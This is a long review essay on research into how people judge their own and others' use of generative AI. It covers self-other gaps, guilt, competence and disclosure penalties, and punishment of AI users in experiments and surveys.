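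The business school describes the result as a double standard, but the participants' reasoning, as the researchers reconstruct it, doesn't require one. A student who thinks it is fine to get ideas from ChatGPT but wrong to hand in an essay it wrote can apply that rule to the whole class, herself included. If she also believes that she gets ideas from it while her classmates hand in its essays, she will find her own use more acceptable than theirs. She may be badly wrong about how she or her classmates use it, but she would still be applying the same rule to everyone.

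### Why the two papers disagree about acceptability

The studies most likely disagree because they asked about different kinds of tools. Purcell and colleagues showed participants what each tool did, such as changing a face during a video call, and each tool did the same thing for every user. ChatGPT, by contrast, can supply one idea for a cover letter or write the entire letter. Participants who judged "using ChatGPT" had to imagine the details, and they did so more charitably for themselves than for other people. If this is right, people are more lenient with themselves only when the question lets them imagine the same activity in different ways.

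Experience may also matter. Many people in the earlier surveys were judging unfamiliar tools that they did not expect to use, whereas many of the later participants had just used ChatGPT or were recalling a time when they had. People have a motive to find what they have done acceptable. If that motive explains the leniency, participants who actually wrote a cover letter with ChatGPT should be more lenient than those who only imagined doing so.

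The tasks differed too. Having software brighten one's voice or face is a little embarrassing, and a person can disapprove of doing it himself but think others are free to. Writing a cover letter is a chore done in competition with other applicants, so someone who resents their use of ChatGPT may be thinking about the job as much as about honesty.

The studies also differ in who the "others" are. Purcell and colleagues did not define the word, as Setionago points out, so a participant could have had friends, colleagues or strangers in mind. In the ChatGPT studies, participants judged someone who was making the same thing as they were. The choice can change the answer considerably, because people seem readier to suspect the general population of using AI than to suspect people they know well. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans in November 2024 what share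 of people had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else. The average guess was 42.4% for the general population and 34.0% for the participant's own friends, relatives and close colleagues.

These differences all occur together, so we can't tell from the two papers which of them matters. An experiment could separate them by asking people to judge the same uses of ChatGPT by themselves, a friend and a stranger. One use would be specific, such as pasting in its first draft unchanged, and another would be left vague. If people are lenient because they fill in missing details, they should be lenient only about the vague use.

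Cardon and Coman later ran a study similar to part of this design. According to Dolan (2025), *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, they showed each of 1,158 American professionals one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The email came from either the participant or their supervisor, and AI's help ranged from light editing to writing almost all of the text from a short prompt. In some scenarios, participants could read the prompt.

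Participants judged their own AI-assisted writing more favourably than their supervisor's. They tended to see AI as helpful when they imagined using it themselves, while a supervisor's use of it made them doubt the supervisor's sincerity. The scenario told them how much the AI had done, so they had less to guess than the people who judged cover letters. This suggests that the difference doesn't come only from assuming that other people leave more of the work to AI. It also fits the broader finding that observers think less of people they know to have used AI.

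But a supervisor's praise is part of what employees get for their effort, and an employee who writes "well done, everyone" to the same team isn't giving that kind of reward. The study therefore can't distinguish leniency towards oneself from strictness towards people in charge. Participants also judged whether using AI was acceptable separately from what they thought of the sender. Only about 40% considered a supervisor who had relied heavily on AI sincere, yet most said they had no problem with supervisors using it for such an email. A version with a colleague of equal rank would be a better replication of the 2024 result.

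### Guilt about one's own use

*Using AI to Write Love Notes Can Make You Feel Guilty*, by Givi, Kirk and Hass, describes five experiments in which hundreds of participants imagined using generative AI to write messages to people they loved, such as birthday cards, love letters and emails of appreciation. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* also recounts the experiments. In every scenario, people felt guiltier when AI had written the message than when they had written it themselves, which suggests that they were not simply lenient with themselves about using AI.

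The researchers attribute the guilt to what they call a source-credit discrepancy, a mismatch between a message's apparent author and its real one. In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, Hass distinguishes guilt from embarrassment and shame. Guilt, she says, concerns doing something that feels wrong to oneself, not only how one looks to others. The sender of a generated love letter has misrepresented herself to someone who assumes she chose the words. Purcell and colleagues explained people's reluctance to use messaging tools by concern for reputation. Guilt is a different reason, since a sender can feel it about a letter that nobody will ever question.

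These experiments are compatible with the ChatGPT studies. Participants in those studies disapproved of outsourcing, but were lenient with themselves because they believed their own use was something else. A person who copies a generated message and signs it has outsourced it. People in the guilt scenarios therefore cannot believe they did something else, and they condemn the act even when it is their own. The colleague who sent the office worker a generated condolence note might well have felt guilty about it, in which case the two would agree about what he did.

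They do not show, however, that people are as strict with themselves as with others. The comparison was between two ways of writing one's own message, and somebody can feel guilty about sending a generated birthday card and still think much worse of a friend who sends one. The participants also only imagined the situation, and people may feel less guilt, or none, when they are actually late for a dinner and the generated card is good.

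Some evidence of unease comes from people who actually used the tool. In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity*, Mei, Brewis and colleagues had 225 university students do a creative writing task, some with ChatGPT and a control group without it. The students with ChatGPT produced more creative work, but they valued and enjoyed the task less, and the help raised moral concerns. None of the students were writing to a loved one, so the discomfort isn't limited to intimate messages.

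In *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (Aal, Aal and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers describe how they came to use AI. One felt guilty at first, even when he was only playing with the tools, but the feeling eased as he made them part of his work. Another remained deeply uncomfortable with using AI for everyday or professional tasks. A third felt guilty about delegating work he used to do himself. Accounts from three academics who chose to write about guilt are weak evidence of how common it is. But the first case suggests that guilt may fade with habit. If so, people who use AI daily would judge themselves less harshly than beginners do.

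*Social Judgments of Generative AI Users*, a review published in July 2026, offers a way to explain leniency and guilt together. It applies attribution theory, which concerns how people explain their own and others' conduct, to earlier research on AI users. It separates the user's perspective from the observer's, and judgments of competence (whether someone is able) from judgments of warmth (whether someone is kind and sincere). Its central claim is that the explanations people give for AI use predictably shape these judgments.

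A cover letter mainly displays competence, while a love letter mainly displays warmth. A writer can tell herself that she was able to write the cover letter and merely saved time, but she can't as easily tell herself that she took trouble over the love letter when she knows she didn't. On this reading, users would excuse themselves more readily when competence is at stake than when warmth is. The students in the creative writing experiment don't fit this reading well, since they had moral concerns about a task that displayed ability.

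The review is a synthesis, so it depends on the studies it covers. Like the older actor-observer hypothesis, the prediction should also depend on whether colleagues see a given use of AI as cheating or as a clever way to save time.

### Whether the gap is a bias

In the title of their paper, Celiktutan and her co-authors call the self-other gap a bias, and others have adopted the description. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), a paper on how teams keep track of who knows what when some members use AI, cites the finding as a bias and predicts that it will harm trust between colleagues. The obvious objection is that users know how they used ChatGPT and observers have to guess, so their answers can differ without either being unfair.

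The objection is sound for any single case but doesn't fully account for the averages. If the people who judged their own work and the people who judged someone else's came from the same pool, the typical "someone else" is much like the typical participant. An observer who knows nothing about a particular user will often be wrong, but errors that come only from this ignorance should cancel out across observers, leaving their average estimate close to the true average.

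The 16-point difference means that at least one group was wrong on average, but it doesn't show which, because the two groups' errors differ by 16 points whatever the true share is. If users contributed 54%, observers underestimated their share by 16 points. If users contributed 38%, they overestimated their own share by 16 points. If they contributed 30%, both groups overestimated it, users by 24 points and observers by eight.

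Both groups could be right only if they had different people in mind. A participant paid to write a cover letter with ChatGPT may take some care over it, while an observer who imagines "a student" doing an assignment may think of someone rushing late at night to meet a deadline the next morning.

People can be wrong about how others use AI without being self-serving. A student who has read many articles about cheating, and has never watched a classmate use ChatGPT carefully, will probably overestimate how much work her classmates outsource to it. Her estimate is biased in the statistical sense because it is wrong in a consistent direction. But it may be a fair conclusion from what she has seen, and she might correct it as soon as she saw more. In ordinary speech, "bias" suggests that she wants to look better than other people, which needs separate evidence.

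Users' knowledge of their own behavior is also limited. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people who write with AI, notes that earlier researchers found differences between the authorship writers claimed and their measured contributions, and that few studies had examined the two together. Tuk has said that people tend to overestimate their contribution to what they make with ChatGPT. The team tried to check participants' accuracy with a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

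AI detectors are a poor way to settle this question. Zhu and Molnar point out that nobody can reliably determine how much AI was involved in a message, especially when it mixes human and machine writing. Detectors also examine wording, while people who divide credit between themselves and ChatGPT presumably count ideas as well. A student who takes every idea from ChatGPT and rewrites it in her own words may pass as the sole author, while one who dictates her own argument and has ChatGPT tidy the prose may not.

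Other researchers have compared people's guesses about others' use with what those others report, and the errors go in different directions. In a survey described in *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024), programming students rated their own use of language models in assignments at 3.5 out of 5 on average and their peers' use at 4.3. In interviews, some of the more experienced students, who had taken their first programming classes without such tools, worried that the tools were undermining their peers' grasp of the basics.

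Students at an American liberal arts college came much closer. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 474 of them guessed on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% reported using it at least occasionally during the semester. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because one is for regular use and the other includes occasional use. Average guesses hardly varied between groups of students, from 63% to 69%, while reported use ranged from 53% to 81%. The students' good guesses about the overall level therefore don't show that they knew who was using AI.

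Zhu and Molnar found an error in the opposite direction and conclude that people underestimate others' use. In the previous two weeks, 45.7% of their participants had used a chatbot for a message to someone, but on average the participants guessed that a smaller share of Americans had ever done so. The conclusion is not certain, because the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay, and they probably use chatbots more than the average American. Still, the result doesn't fit a general tendency to think that everyone else uses AI more. It fits better with other evidence that recipients rarely suspect AI unless someone raises the possibility.

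In the last two studies, people or groups who used AI more also gave higher estimates of others' use. People evidently base their guesses about others partly on their own habits. That would tend to narrow any gap between people's own use and their estimates of others' use, so whatever produces the gap must outweigh this effect.

These three surveys measured how many people use AI, or how often, but the dispute is about what they do with it. In *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use*, Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues (2026) asked students both how much they used AI and what they used it for. They followed 103 pairs of students through a month-long project in an introductory programming course at a European university. The students had chosen their own partners, and most already knew them. Three times during the project, each student reported what percentage of their own programming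 involved AI and guessed the percentage for their partner. In the second and third surveys, they did the same for ten activities, such as debugging, writing tests or having AI produce an entire feature.

The students knew little about their partners' habits. The correlation between a student's guesses across the ten activities and the partner's own reports was 0.34 in the middle of the project and 0.27 near the end, where 1 would mean the guesses ranked the activities perfectly. A month of shared work had not improved their guesses. The most important error for the dispute is that, in the middle of the project, students underestimated how often their partners had AI write whole features. This is the clearest form of outsourcing, and by the account in the ChatGPT studies, observers should have overestimated it.

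The results may differ because these students were judging partners they had chosen, whereas participants in the ChatGPT studies were judging strangers. Zhu and Molnar's participants also expected less AI use from close contacts. Programming may also differ from essay writing, since students could see using AI to generate a feature as normal and so report it freely.

Graf and colleagues had data that could have revealed a self-other gap more directly. For each pair, they calculated whether the two partners agreed about who used AI more. A student's score was positive if she thought she was the heavier user and negative if she thought her partner was, and the researchers added the two partners' scores. The scores cancel out if the partners agree, and the sum is negative if each believes that the other relies on AI more. But the analysis used only the size of the sum, so it didn't distinguish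 pairs in which each partner thought the other was the heavier user from pairs in which each claimed to be. The proportion of pairs with a substantial disagreement fell from 24% at the start to 14% at the end. Larger disagreements at the start were associated with lower project scores, though the study can't show that the disagreements caused the lower scores.

All these comparisons rely on people's reports of their own use, and those reports are in doubt. A decisive test would have participants write a cover letter in a program that saves every prompt, answer and change to the text. Afterwards they would answer questions that the record can settle, such as how many of the final sentences came from ChatGPT unchanged and whether they had written anything before they first asked for help. Other people, drawn at random from the same pool and told exactly what the writers had to do, would answer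 the same questions about a writer they had not seen. The researchers could pay both groups for accuracy, to discourage flattery and careless guesses.

The record would show which group was wrong and by how much. Testing whether people also apply a different standard to themselves would require observers to read every prompt in the record before judging how acceptable the writer's conduct was. If writers and observers then agreed, the gap in acceptability would have come from missing information. If writers still rated their own conduct as more acceptable than observers did, missing information could not explain the remaining gap.

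Writers may still judge their own use more kindly only because they know things no record contains, such as how long they thought before typing. To remove this doubt, the researchers could wait some weeks and then give each writer several records to judge, including the writer's own, with names and identifying details changed. Some writers would recognise their own work and would have to be left out. Any remaining writer who judged the disguised record more harshly than she had judged the same conduct under her own name would be applying a double standard.

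## How known AI users are judged

Since 2025, researchers have told thousands of people that somebody used AI for a task and asked what they thought of that person. On average, participants rate the AI user lower on competence, diligence or character than someone who did the task another way. Researchers call this difference a social evaluation penalty.

A penalty for known AI users doesn't alone show that people judge others' AI use more harshly than their own, since people who never use AI can consistently disapprove of it. The penalty adds to the apparent contradiction between public hostility and personal enthusiasm only if AI users impose it on one another, so it matters whether the judges used AI themselves.

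### Help from AI and other help at work

The term "social evaluation penalty" comes from *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), which reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. In *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), Reif says she had met employees at several organisations who had no complaint about AI's output but hesitated to use it because of the social consequences. She wanted to know whether their fear was justified.

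The team first asked 497 people to imagine doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool, and to predict how managers and coworkers would see them. Those who imagined using AI expected to seem lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent than the dashboard group did, and they were less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used. Both groups imagined using software, so their fear of being judged was specific to AI.

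Next, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They rated the employees with AI help as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. Employees who got other help had also done less of the work alone, so receiving help does not by itself explain the lower ratings. The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 versions of the descriptions, and the penalty appeared regardless.

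*Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll about the first three experiments, attributes the penalty to ambiguity. AI reduces the effort and ability needed for a good result, so the result is weaker evidence of either, and observers infer that the employee lacks both. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because a colleague's help also weakens the evidence. Reif suggests that observers may also make assumptions about how AI users spend the time they save. If an employee finishes a report in ten minutes, for example, observers may assume that he spends the rest of the hour on his phone rather than on another report.

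In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate performed, so they had a reason to set aside personal distaste. Managers who did not use AI themselves tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users.

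The last experiment looked at why. Its 1,006 participants assessed imaginary job applicants, some of whom regularly used AI and some of whom used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. The job was either manual, such as writing notes by hand, or digital, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who did not use AI were more likely to think that the AI users were lazy, which made them rate those applicants as less suited to the job, especially a manual one. For the digital job, the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited.

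Employers evidently weigh an applicant's character against the usefulness of his tools. An employer may think an applicant who uses AI is a little lazy and still hire him because he will get the necessary emails written. Ratings of laziness therefore overstate how much AI use hurts an applicant's chances when the tool suits the work, and an employer who hires him may still have a poor opinion of him.

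### Identical code

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues gave 1,026 software engineers the same snippet of Python code and told them that another engineer had written it, either with or without AI. Those told that AI had helped rated the engineer's competence 9% lower.

Çıtak (2025), *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that engineers rated the competence of the code's author on an 11-point scale at an average of 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it. Ratings of the code itself did not differ significantly (7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it). The difference in competence ratings is about 0.31 standard deviations, which is noticeable but modest. If we drew one competence rating at random from each group, the author without AI would be rated higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI use made no difference.

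LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) quotes Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize and finds the result reasonable. He argues that an engineer who used AI may not fully understand the code, and says he would think more of a colleague who found an elegant proof unaided than of one who got it from a model. He has a point, because the engineers were rating a person, and good code is weaker evidence of skill if the author had help. A lower rating for the same code is not necessarily prejudice.

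His argument doesn't explain why the penalty depended on the author's gender. The researchers told half the engineers that the author was a man and the other half that the author was a woman. AI use lowered the man's rating by 0.41 points and the woman's by 0.83. Gai told HR Reporter, in *‘Competence penalty’*, that men's ratings stayed the same, but these figures show that they fell, though by less than women's.

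Acar and colleagues also say that the penalty was more severe for older workers, but their experiment varied only gender, and the evidence about age comes from other parts of the research. In a survey of 919 engineers, those aged 32 or over, who count as "mature" at this company, were slightly more inclined to agree that their manager would think less of their coding if they used AI. They averaged 1.96 on a seven-point scale, against 1.77 for younger engineers. Both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, so only a minority can have expected much of a penalty. Of those who expected a large penalty, 33% had adopted the company's AI tool, compared with 61% of those who expected almost none.

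*Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* (2026), a commentary on stereotypes, offers a possible reason for the harsher treatment of women. If people already expect members of a group to lack ability or motivation, they may see AI as a way of covering up the lack, while the same use looks normal in a member of a more privileged group. The experiments only partly support this. Reif and colleagues found no difference by gender or age. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (October 2026), 1,030 people read advertisements for fictitious family doctors who stated either that they used AI or that they never did. People saw the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent and were less willing to book an appointment with them, but the doctors' demographics made little difference.

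The extra penalty for women may therefore occur only in particular workplaces, such as an engineering department where most people are men. In the doctors' advertisements, a doctor who says she never uses AI is presenting that as a selling point, so part of the difference may be a bonus for her rather than a penalty for the doctor who does use it.

### Vows, apologies and schedules

In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett compared a much wider range of tasks, from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Across six preregistered studies, the 3,935 British participants most harshly judged people who used AI for personal messages, seeing them as lazier, less caring, less authentic and less trustworthy. They were far less critical of people who used it for code or schedules.

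The researchers' explanation goes beyond the effort heuristic, which concerns how good a piece of work seems. If a groom has a chatbot write his vows, his guests may conclude that he didn't think the vows, or the bride, were worth an evening of his time. People don't draw that conclusion from a generated schedule, because a schedule only has to work. Participants thought less of both the outsourced work and the person who outsourced it.

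Observers still penalized people for using AI for personal messages, such as love letters and apologies, when the users finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. This suggests that observers object to AI in these messages not only because they assume the user outsourced the work, as they did in the ChatGPT studies of 2024.

The mild judgments of code seem to conflict with the experiment on Python because the two teams asked different people about different traits. Claessens and colleagues were mainly interested in moral character, and few members of the British public care how a stranger produces software. The engineers in the Python experiment were judging competence at their own trade. A person can lose standing among programmers for a generated function and among friends for a generated apology, even if neither group shares the other's complaint.

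### Paying to punish AI users

Participants lose no money by calling a stranger lazy on a questionnaire. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up their own money to make AI users poorer.

The researchers first paid 143 people in the UK to count particular emojis, such as mice, in five increasingly difficult grids of pictures. Each person received £1 plus 20p for every correct count. Four people had to work unaided, while the rest could press a button to see an answer that Google's Gemini model had produced in advance. The researchers recorded how many times each of 89 people pressed it, and these people knew that others would see the number. The other 50 reported their own use, knowing that others would see only this report.

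Then 491 other people, recruited to be representative of the UK population, decided whether to reduce the bonuses of counters who had got all five grids right and so earned the full £1, or 100 tokens. For each decision, the judge received 40 tokens, worth 40p, and could spend up to 20 of them, each of which destroyed five of the counter's tokens. Nobody received the destroyed money, so a judge who spent anything made both people poorer. Economists call this a money-burning game.

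Suppose a judge spends seven of her 40 tokens to reduce the bonus of a counter who pressed the button for all five grids. Each token removes five from the bonus, so it falls from 100 tokens to 65, and the judge keeps 33. She has paid 7p to take 35p from a stranger. Spending 20 tokens would have wiped out the bonus and left her with 20p. Each judge made 13 such decisions, with a fresh 40 tokens each time, and the researchers carried out one of them, chosen at random.

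On average, the judges behaved much like the one in this example.

| Grids for which the counter used AI | Share of bonus destroyed, use observed | Share of bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

On average, judges destroyed 36% of the bonus of counters who had relied wholly on AI. They also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of people who had no access to AI, because some players in such games destroy money for no apparent reason. Reliance on AI therefore accounts for roughly 26 of the 36 percentage points. Half of the judges destroyed 20% or less of a full AI user's bonus, which costs four tokens at most, but a harsher minority raised the average.

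Counters who said they had not used AI lost slightly more than counters whom the researchers had observed not using it. Niszczota and Grützner attribute this to distrust, since a secret user would also deny using AI when it is available and people disapprove of it. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is only 1.8 points, which a judge could impose for less than half a token. It is statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a smaller one limited to each judge's first set of decisions. The smaller analysis gave an estimate at least as large but much less certain, so it neither confirms the distrust nor rules it out. The researchers add that the judges saw claims of no use mixed in with admissions of heavy use, which may have made the judges more suspicious than they would be elsewhere.

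People who admitted to using AI for every grid were punished less than people whom the researchers had observed doing so. Niszczota and Grützner suggest that judges take such an admission at face value, but that alone would lead them to punish admitted and observed use equally. Perhaps judges also gave people some credit for admitting it.

The counting task makes all these results hard to apply to ordinary work. It tested little besides patience, and a counter who pressed the button five times had done almost nothing for his bonus. An accountant who uses AI still has to choose what to ask and check the answer, and her client cares more about the accounts than about how hard she worked on them. However, the counters broke no rule, since the researchers had offered them the button, and its answers were always correct, so judges who punished them cannot have been worried about errors. They seem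 to have cared that the counters had not earned the money, and those who rated AI users as lazier tended to destroy more of it. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may have given those ratings partly to justify having just destroyed the money.

### Coworkers and classmates

Reif and colleagues warn that their participants were reporting first impressions of strangers. A coworker who has worked hard for ten years might lose little respect by starting to use a chatbot. Studies from 2026 have begun to look at people who know each other, but most rely on surveys and can't establish causation.

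Zhang, Geng and Qi (2026), in *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, asked 406 Chinese students about a particular classmate who used AI. The more the classmate seemed to rely on AI, the less the student trusted them, but the correlation was only −0.19, so differences in perceived AI use account for less than 4% of the differences in trust. Students also saw heavier users as a little less warm and less competent. Among classmates who seemed to understand AI well, use was linked to trust only indirectly, through warmth and competence. As with the Airbnb hosts, the distrust may have come first and influenced the students' estimates of AI use.

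People may be less willing to help a coworker who seems to work closely with AI. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (Wu and Jiao, 2026) found this by surveying 375 people twice about a colleague and running an experiment with imaginary scenarios. People were less willing to help partly because they thought the colleague was lazy, but more because they suspected him of avoiding responsibility. If a forecast he made with AI turns out badly, for example, he can blame the software, and a coworker who helped him may end up sharing the blame. Both suspicions were stronger when the colleague's tasks and the AI's were so intertwined that a coworker could not tell who had done what.

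Colleagues can disapprove of an employee's use of AI because they are unsure who will answer for the system's mistakes, even if the employee works late every night. A manager could presumably reduce this suspicion by making it clear that the employee is accountable for whatever he hands in.

Reactions to a colleague's success with AI are not always hostile. Wang (2026), in *Inspired or entitled?*, argues that once everybody uses AI, colleagues learn little from the fact that someone uses it and pay more attention to the results. Wang tested this in an experiment with 240 full-time employees and a field study of 360 employee-supervisor pairs. When people depended on each other's work, a colleague's good results with AI were associated with efforts to learn how he had achieved them, and those efforts were associated with better performance of their own. When people worked separately, the same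 success was associated with a feeling that they deserved equal rewards without equal effort, and with worse performance.

The two studies mean different things by "interdependence", which appears to do harm in one and good in the other. Wu and Jiao studied how closely an employee's work is tied to the AI's, which obscures who did what. Wang studied how closely colleagues' work is tied together, which gives each of them a stake in the others' success.

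In a small experiment reported in *The New Social Image* (June 2026), participants considered AI use at work from their own point of view and from that of a peer. Higher AI competency made their feelings more positive when they considered themselves and less positive when they considered a peer. This resembles the self-other gap from 2024, which concerned acceptability rather than feelings.

### Judges who use AI themselves

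Much of the evidence suggests that the penalty comes mainly from people who don't use AI. In the hiring experiment, managers tended to prefer candidates whose AI use was similar to their own, and Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a page about the research by Reif and colleagues, reports that the bias disappears among frequent users. In the experiment on Python code, engineers who had not adopted the company's AI tool rated authors 0.90 points lower for using AI, while adopters rated them about the same whether or not they used it. Men who had not adopted the tool gave women who used AI the largest penalty, 1.79 points.

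In the hiring experiment, managers who often used AI leaned towards candidates who used it daily, and so marked down those who did not. People may prefer applicants who work the way they do.

The most striking null result comes from Microsoft. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 of the company's engineers each review four pieces of code in late 2025. The message accompanying each piece ended with a sentence stating whether AI had assisted with the code. The researchers also varied whether the author was a junior engineer or a principal engineer, several grades higher. Of the reviewers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves, at least occasionally.

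The reviewers did not penalise authors for using AI. The estimated effect on competence ratings was −0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.13 to +0.06. The penalty in the earlier study would be about −0.28 on the same scale. The same reviewers rated junior authors 0.18 standard deviations less competent than principal engineers for identical code, so they were capable of bias.

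Many reviewers may not have noticed the sentence about AI. The author's title appeared at the top of the page beside a name and photograph, while the AI use was mentioned in the text of the message, and the researchers did not check whether each reviewer had read it. Some certainly had, since 28 of 238 written comments mentioned AI when the message said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author had not. Microsoft's engineers might also hesitate to criticize AI in a study run largely by their employer, which sells AI coding tools.

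Besides having different habits from the engineers in the earlier experiment, Microsoft's engineers work in an organisation that approves of AI, and they answered when AI had become more common. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from a company that sells workplace software, reports that AI users hardly suffer from a reputation for laziness in firms that celebrate AI use. Approval from managers and peers may therefore protect users as much as the judge's own experience with AI does. But adopters and non-adopters at the Chinese company worked for the same employer, which had promoted its tool to everyone, so workplace norms are unlikely to explain the whole difference between them.

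That difference still doesn't show that using AI makes people more lenient, because the researchers in these studies didn't choose at random who would use it. Engineers who thought a good programmer shouldn't need AI probably refused to use it and then gave lower ratings to those who did. To separate the effect of experience from that of prior opinions, an employer could give the tool to a random half of its staff and have everyone judge the same AI users some months later.

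Other results suggest that AI users also judge people for using AI, but less harshly. In the money-burning game, judges who often used language models increased their punishment less steeply as a counter's reliance on AI grew. By the study's estimates, though, even the most frequent users destroyed more of the bonus the more a counter had used AI. Neither knowledge of language models nor interest in technology made a clear difference. With the doctors' advertisements, the penalty was larger among younger participants. If they use AI more than older participants do, as in the American polls, this result counts against the idea that familiarity makes people more tolerant.

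The clearest evidence that AI users penalise other AI users comes from a field experiment. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would help decide which of them to invite back for a second session at double the pay. Some freelancers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

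Those in the second group switched less often, in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and were less accurate, at 76.4% instead of 79.1%. This happened even though Almog had told everyone that the specialist would look for whoever was likely to be most accurate next time. Assuring them that the specialist knew of their good record on Upwork did not help. They seem to have worried more about appearing to lack confidence in their own judgment than about looking lazy. More than twice as many chose to have feedback on their public profiles praise that confidence when the feedback was going to mention their AI use.

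Almog then asked the freelancers who returned for the second session to rate one another. They had all done the same job with the same AI, and they saw each person's accuracy and reliance on AI in the first session. Their pay depended on their eventual partner's accuracy, so they had a financial reason to ignore everything else. They still gave people lower ratings for relying on the AI. Accepting three more recommendations lowered a person's rating slightly more than getting an answer wrong. These lower ratings are hard to justify as predictions of accuracy, since the freelancers who had cut back on the AI's advice when observed had become less accurate.

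These judges had used AI themselves, but they may have relied on it less than the people they marked down. A freelancer who switched a quarter of his answers could disapprove of someone who switched half without applying a double standard. Almog's data include how often each judge followed the AI in the first session, so they could help show whether judges marked down people who had relied on it no more than they had themselves.

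## Disclosing AI use, hiding it and being found out

In the experiments on known users, a researcher told the judges which people had used AI. At work and among friends, users usually decide for themselves whether to disclose it. If they don't, someone else may reveal it later (exposure). If the colleague who used a chatbot to write the office worker a condolence note had said so in the note, she would probably have been annoyed straight away. He kept quiet, so when she found out, she also learned that he had let her believe the words were his.

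If people who admit to using AI lose trust and people who hide it don't, much AI use will go undisclosed, and disapproval will fall mainly on those who admit it.

### What disclosure costs

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. This loss of trust is the disclosure penalty. The tasks included routine emails, application letters, estimates of tax refunds and graphic design, according to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, an article by the two researchers. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors.

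Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who did so 20% less. Glessmer (2025), a university teacher who blogged about the paper, adds that students trusted the professor less than one who had used a teaching assistant. Using an assistant is also delegation, so the students were not objecting only to that.

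Much of the "disclosure penalty" may be a response to the AI use that is disclosed, although the term suggests that people lose trust for being honest. People who are told nothing about AI presumably assume a person did the work, so they differ from people who are told about it both in what they believe about the work and in whether anyone has been frank with them. Schilke describes a trade-off of this kind, in which the penalty for what someone reveals can outweigh the trust gained by revealing it.

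In experiments, trust falls further when a third party reveals the AI use than when the user discloses it. Judges know about the AI in both cases, so the user apparently gets some credit for disclosing it, though not enough to prevent a loss of trust. Schilke calls exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". However, he and Reimann also found that disclosure lowered trust when judges already knew that AI was involved. Mentioning it may therefore reduce trust slightly in itself, perhaps because it makes people think about whether the AI should have been used.

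Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" both for messages that AI had written entirely and for those it had only helped to write. But limited use sometimes does less damage. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment on apologies in which the harm was smaller when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar.

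News organisations face a similar problem. In a 2022 study of more than 4,000 people, labelling a story as AI-generated lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, according to UVA Darden, the business school where one of the researchers works. Trust fell whether the story was true or false, so the label did not help readers tell true stories from false ones. Yet in a survey led by the nonprofit Trusting News, 94% of news readers wanted to know when journalists used AI.

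The amount of detail in a disclosure may affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared news articles that had no disclosure, a single line or a detailed account of how AI had contributed. Trust fell only with the detailed version, although about two thirds of the participants said they preferred it. A single line may reassure readers that nothing is being hidden without making them think about what the AI did. It is also easy to miss, as some of Microsoft's engineers may have missed the sentence about AI in their code reviews.

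AI users impose the disclosure penalty too. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but not among people who used AI often. In their EGADE article, they call this a form of "interpersonal hypocrisy". That conclusion seems hasty, since a student who uses a chatbot to plan essays can, without contradiction, object to a professor who uses one to grade them.

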